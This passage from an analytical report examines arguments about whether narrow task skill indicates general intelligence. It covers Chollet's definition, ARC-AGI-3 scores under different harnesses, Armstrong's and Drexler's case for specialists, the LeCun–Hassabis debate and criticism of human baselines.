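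Defenders of the objection have two replies. The first is that prediction was only part of the training. Developers also trained the models on conversation, instructions and code, and paid people to choose the better of several answers, so some of the breadth came from work aimed at particular skills. The second is that the models may have gone much further than earlier systems along a route that still does not lead to general intelligence. The Yale Review quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, saying that the models "generalize dramatically worse than people". *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) similarly argues that scale alone cannot close the gap between narrow and general systems, and points to the human tuning and task-by-task specialisation behind good benchmark results. MAVLab's repeated changes to its drone's rewards are a clear example of such work. Outsiders cannot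 easily tell how much of it goes into a commercial language model.

A more cautious version of the inference treats the method, rather than the machine, as the step toward general intelligence. Researchers introduced the transformer in 2017 for translation, a fairly narrow job, and it became the basis of nearly all general-purpose models. So work on a narrow problem can lead to general systems. But the Kalman filter has spread to thousands of applications without making any of them more general. We cannot tell in advance from the record of controllers which methods will lead to general systems, as the transformer did.

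### Skill that somebody else paid for

The opposite conclusion is that success at a task tells us nothing:

- Premise: with enough knowledge from designers, or enough training data, a system can reach almost any level of skill at a fixed task.
- Premise: intelligence is efficiency in acquiring new skills, not the possession of skills.
- Conclusion: skill at a task shows nothing about a system's intelligence.

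François Chollet, a software engineer, made this case in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns what it already knows and what it experiences into skill at tasks that are new to it. Leaving out the weights he gives to different tasks, the definition comes to an average, over a chosen range of tasks, of

generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

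*Priors* are the part of the solution that was in the system from the start. *Experience* is the relevant information it receives while learning. *Generalisation difficulty* is how far the test goes beyond anything the learner could simply have copied from its training. Some invented figures show how the measure works:

| Learner | Generalisation difficulty | Priors | Experience | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
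| A program whose designers wrote in the whole solution | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| A policy trained at length on the course where it will race | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| A person who works out an unfamiliar game in a few minutes | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

All three may perform equally well in the end. Strictly, the definition applies to whatever does the learning, and a finished controller no longer learns. For a racing drone, the learner would be the training algorithm together with the engineers who kept correcting it.

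Controllers are about the best evidence there is for Chollet's premise that developers can give a system skill by supplying knowledge or practice. Engineers used equations and proofs to make a rocket land, and Swift's developers used simulated practice to train it to race. Chollet's other premise is a proposal about how to use the word "intelligence", so no finding about controllers can confirm it.

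Yudkowsky (2013) remarks in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that if something can build a Dyson sphere (a structure around a star that collects its energy), it hardly matters whether we call it intelligent. The same goes for a system that already has every skill its owner wants. Chollet's supporters can answer that the difference between having skills and being able to acquire new ones matters as soon as conditions change. Ariane 5's software was built for Ariane 4's trajectory and had no way of learning to handle another.

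A more serious problem is the word "nothing". Designers can only prepare a system for tasks they expect, or for similar ones. If a system does well at a task that nobody prepared it for, its skill is evidence of an ability to learn. Chollet accepts this, and his tests depend on it.

### ARC-AGI-3 and its harnesses

Chollet and others run the ARC Prize, which publishes a series of tests called ARC-AGI. The third, ARC-AGI-3, appeared in March 2026 and consists of small turn-based games without instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a set of permitted actions, and has to discover the rules and the aim by trying those actions. The games are meant to require only basic knowledge that everyone shares, such as what an object is.

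The score depends on the number of actions a player needs. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set the baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who completed it. A player who completes every level without exceeding the baseline scores 100 per cent. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the best verified score of a leading AI model at the launch was 0.51 per cent.

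ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports two scores for the same model, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent. The difference is due to the *harness*, the software that passes information to a model and carries out its commands. ARC Prize keeps its standard harness simple and uses the same one for every company. It lets the model write notes and keep them for later moves.

OpenAI had complained about this harness in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI changed one setting to keep the reasoning and another to summarise old material instead of deleting it. The score of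 an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, almost tripled on the published games. ARC Prize's second harness for Astra, the Provider Adapter, has the same two features.

| Model | Harness | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | Unpublished | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | Published | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's two settings | Published | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Schema | Published | 95.4% |
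| GPT-6 Astra | Standard | Unpublished | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | Unpublished | 99.9% |

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises the widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent because the two scores came from different harnesses. In the same harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent to Sol's 7.8, which is still an enormous improvement in a couple of months. TNW also notes that Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning turned off, far more than in the standard harness at maximum effort.

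Schema, the harness that Zeng and colleagues built, goes further than improving the memory by making the model write the rules of each game as a program, test that program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. Zeng and colleagues reported the scores themselves, and ARC Prize has not verified them. They reran any game that scored below 80 and kept the better result. Other teams report similar jumps for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.2 per cent in the standard harness. According to TNW, it cleared every level in a harness from Nvidia, and the makers of the software kit Strands Agents claim 99.95 per cent with theirs.

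In Chollet's terms, the dispute is about whether a harness adds priors. A setting that preserves old reasoning contains no information about any game. It would be strange to test how fast a person learns by denying them all memory of their earlier thoughts except some notes. Schema adds more priors, since people decided that the model should proceed like a physicist, but the procedure is the same for every game, whereas rocket engineers had to supply a new one for each new kind of landing. The unpublished games are the better test, because a team can unintentionally adjust a harness to published ones.

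ARC Prize believes that an artificial general intelligence should manage with the plain harness, and that a shared harness allows consistent comparison between companies. Both points are reasonable, but people who buy a model use it with a harness, so the combined system matters more in practice. ARC Prize plans to publish both kinds of result from now on.

The result challenges the view that general models have only gained skills through extensive training. In the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the human median on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient in this way even after machines could finish the games. It now says that Astra meets the standard set by the test, but does not claim that Astra is a general intelligence.

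One good reason for that caution is that the count of actions covers only experience within the game. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much relevant experience Astra gained in training, or whether the company trained it on similar games after March, so the "priors + experience" in Chollet's formula are largely unknown. The games are also deterministic, have fixed aims and change only when the player moves, whereas a rocket keeps falling while its controller computes. The test also does not score other kinds of efficiency. Even the cheapest run cost more than $17,000, while ARC Prize estimates that the electricity to run a human brain for a 90-minute session would cost 0.6 cents.

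Astra was not the newest model for long. By December, thezvi's newsletter *AI #197* was calling GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model.

### Whether anyone needs generality, or has it

A third group accepts that narrow systems are narrow and sees no problem in it:

- Premise: tasks that seemed to require general intelligence keep falling to narrow systems.
- Premise: for the same effort, a specialist does its task better than a generalist would.
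- Conclusion: we can get what we want from AI without general intelligence.

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, explored this idea in *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* (2014). Computers had won at chess and on the quiz show Jeopardy!, and cars could drive themselves through traffic, all without general intelligence. Anyone who had estimated in 1956 how feasible general intelligence was should therefore have lowered that estimate. Armstrong still thought general intelligence was possible and worth worrying about, but suspected it might be much harder to build than people assumed.

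He illustrates the suspicion with a toy model. A system has social, spatial and scientific intelligence, each on a scale from 0 to 100, and its power is the product of the three. Suppose that the first three systems below take equal effort to build:

| System | Power |
|---|---|
| (10, 10, 10) | 1,000 |
| (20, 20, 5) | 2,000 |
| (100, 5, 5) | 2,500 |
| Two specialists combined badly: (21, 21, 5) | 2,205 |
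| Two specialists combined without loss: (100, 100, 5) | 50,000 |

The specialist is the best of the three. The last two rows show that the argument depends on how well specialists combine. If a social specialist and a spatial one interfere with each other when joined, as Armstrong supposes, the pair is worse than either alone, but if they combine perfectly, the pair is twenty times as powerful. Multiplying also means that a system with a zero anywhere has no power at all. This describes controllers fairly well, since an autopilot, for example, achieves nothing until people supply the destination, the maintenance and a reason to fly.

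Wei Dai, a computer engineer who commented on the post, objected that, if so, evolution should have filled the world with specialised intelligences. Instead it produced people, who can specialise in chemical engineering or programming even though neither field existed when their brains evolved. Armstrong replied that people rank low on any measure that isn't tailored to them, and that a minimum of understanding and planning may achieve a lot. In saying this he conceded a good deal, because it would make a little generality extremely valuable.

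Armstrong's historical premise was also weaker than it looks. Narrow solutions to chess would probably have come first whether or not general intelligence was feasible, because they are easier, so their arrival is only slight evidence against its feasibility. His observation that the field had made very little progress on general systems was fair when he wrote it, but it no longer holds because general-purpose models have arrived since 2014.

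Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, made a more developed case in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). In his view, people want a long list of services from AI, such as translating a document or designing a part, each with a limited aim and a limited time to finish. Developing a new service is also a set of tasks that AI can gradually take over. A large enough collection of services, including the service of making new ones, could do whatever a single general agent could do, without any one system pursuing long-term goals of its own.

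Systems such as Eureka, in which a language model writes the rewards for narrow robot controllers, look quite like this. But the part that makes new services on demand has to cope with jobs nobody foresaw, which is what general intelligence means here. Drexler's argument is therefore stronger support for the claim that we don't need a single general agent than for the claim that we don't need generality. Something also has to coordinate the services. Another comment on Armstrong's post gives the example of planning an expedition like Columbus's. One specialist might know how to charm royalty and another how to inspect ships, but somebody has to decide how much time to spend on each.

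Controllers are strong evidence for the premise that specialists do their own tasks better, since no large language model on a drone could match the speed of MonoRace's policy. But they do not support the conclusion, because people supplied the generality in every case, from choosing a landing site to deciding to ditch in the Hudson, and controllers would not get much done without them.

The stronger form of this inference adds the premises that people are good only at the sort of task evolution prepared them for and that a general intelligence would be good at any task. If both are true, even people lack general intelligence, and generality is an illusion as well as unnecessary.

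Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, put this bluntly on a podcast in December 2025. His main example, reported in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, was chess. He said people are bad at it because they lack the memory and speed to explore the tree of possible moves. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, applies the point to Magnus Carlsen, who may be the best human player ever but is not good at chess compared with an ordinary chess program.

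The paper also argues that specialised systems outperform general ones wherever resources are limited. It cites the no-free-lunch theorem and the problem of *negative transfer*, in which training a network on one task makes it worse at another. AlphaFold became so good at predicting protein structures because its developers designed it only for that task. Goldfeder and colleagues expect that a system built to fold both proteins and laundry would do each job worse than a specialist. Many large models already send each input through only some of their parameters, which the paper takes as a concession by their developers that uniform generality does not work.

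They propose *superhuman adaptable intelligence* as a better goal, meaning a system that can learn to outdo people at anything people can do, and to do useful tasks that people can't. They would measure it by how quickly it learns.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, which would mean doing well in every environment a computer could simulate. Hassabis calls a system general if its architecture could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He thinks human brains and the large models that companies now build are approximately general in this sense, though he accepts that any finite system has to specialise to some degree. He finds it remarkable that people invented chess and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

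Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people are general in neither sense. Even if a brain could in principle compute anything, its limited memory, time and attention let it handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. We feel general because we cannot perceive our blind spots.

Ten switches have 1,024 possible settings, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ (about 10³⁰⁸) possible rules that answer yes or no to each setting. Nobody could learn more than a negligible fraction of them. But nearly all of these rules are arbitrary lists with no pattern, so we lose little by being unable to learn them. If generality means competence at a wide range of tasks that might actually come up, the number of useless rules we can't learn has little bearing on it.

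Yudkowsky's definition avoids the problem by making generality comparative. He describes intelligence as efficient optimisation across domains, and optimisation as steering events towards outcomes that rank high in some order of preference. Deep Blue could only steer a chessboard towards positions it classed as winning. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a human engineer can look at both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure. In this sense, people can be far more general than bees without being able to do everything.

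The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. A system that could learn to beat people at anything people do would count as a general intelligence under most definitions, including this report's working definition. Goldfeder and colleagues reject the word "general" because they think it should mean "universal" and that it leads researchers to imitate people. The two sides do disagree about whether one large model or many specialised ones will learn fastest, and redefining "general" will not settle that question.

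Controllers steer unstable aircraft and time sparks better than people can, but this is weak evidence about how general human intelligence is. Generality depends on how many tasks people can learn to do at all, rather than how well they do each one. Carlsen's weakness against a chess computer is weak evidence for the same reason, since he can also drive a car and hold a conversation, which the program can't do.

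### People as the yardstick

The last inference is about the comparison itself:

- Premise: what people find hard depends on how they evolved and on the bodies they have.
- Premise: a simple machine can therefore beat every person at one task, while a sophisticated one fails at something a small child does easily.
- Conclusion: comparing a machine with people is a poor way to measure its intelligence.

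Mitchell quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec's classic observation that it is comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills in perception and movement. His explanation was that the parts of the brain that control sensing and movement evolved over a billion years, while deliberate reasoning is a thin and recent layer on top. We overlook the older skills because they take us no effort.

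Mitchell gives examples of experts who made the mistake Moravec describes. Google DeepMind's researchers called Go one of the most challenging domains, and she asks who finds it challenging. People find charades easier than Go, but it requires acting, language and a sense of what others are thinking, and in 2021 it was well beyond any machine. In 2016 Andrew Ng, another prominent researcher, suggested that AI could soon automate almost any mental task that takes a person less than a second, which would include recognising what is happening in a street.

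Controllers do not fit Moravec's division between reasoning and movement. Flying a drone through gates requires perception and movement, yet a very small network now does it faster than champions. Holding an aircraft steady also requires sensing and movement, and machines have done it for decades. In both tasks, as in draughts, engineers could fix the conditions in advance. Nobody can do that for a one-year-old crawling through an untidy room. The evidence suggests that how bounded a task is, more than the kind of skill it requires, determines how early machines master it.

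The same evidence firmly supports the premise that human limits are partly accidents of the body. People's delay comes partly from their nerves and muscles. In the laboratory, they could control a faster instability with a stiff stick than with a steering wheel, though their intelligence was the same.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel attack the human standard more generally. It keeps changing, because people stop regarding a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. It is vague about how to balance strengths against weaknesses. It is also hard to justify in principle, since apes presumably have general intelligence too and nobody proposes them as the standard. If we call a language model stupid because it can do nothing in a desert without electricity, a dolphin could fairly call us stupid for how little we can do in the sea.

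They doubt that any single scale could replace the human one. Imagine two systems with these scores:

| | Arithmetic | Vision | Average | Average if vision counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 90 | 10 | 50 | 37 |
| System B | 40 | 50 | 45 | 47 |

System A is ahead if the two skills count equally, and B is ahead if vision counts double. Nothing in nature fixes the weights, so the ranking isn't fixed either. Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that machines have a "strange intelligence", with a pattern of strengths and weaknesses unlike the human one.

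A single test can therefore mislead in either direction. A machine that scores well on an intelligence test may lack the other abilities that usually go with a high score in people. A machine that makes a ridiculous mistake may still be intelligent, just as people are despite being fooled by optical illusions. For example, researchers can make an image classifier give an absurd answer by altering a picture in ways that no person would notice, but experiments suggest that such classifiers are often responding consistently to real patterns that people can't see.

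The obvious defence of the human yardstick is that it answers practical questions. An airline deciding whether it can do without a flight engineer has to compare the machine with flight engineers. Goldfeder and colleagues report that some researchers also defend it because people are the only example of general intelligence we have. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection applies when someone adds up many such comparisons and calls the total intelligence. It doesn't apply to the airline's question, which concerns one job.

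Even then the total may not be entirely arbitrary. Language models' scores on different benchmarks correlate strongly, so many weightings would rank the models in much the same order. This correlation is less useful for comparing a model with a person, because the two may have different patterns of skill. Controllers provide no evidence about how to weight skills, since a system with only one skill has no pattern of skills to weight.

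A human baseline also depends on which people it describes and how they are scored. ARC Prize's figure of 100 per cent for humans comes from its claim that people can solve all of its games. But OpenAI used the official records to estimate that the average human tester would have scored 48 per cent under the rules for machines.
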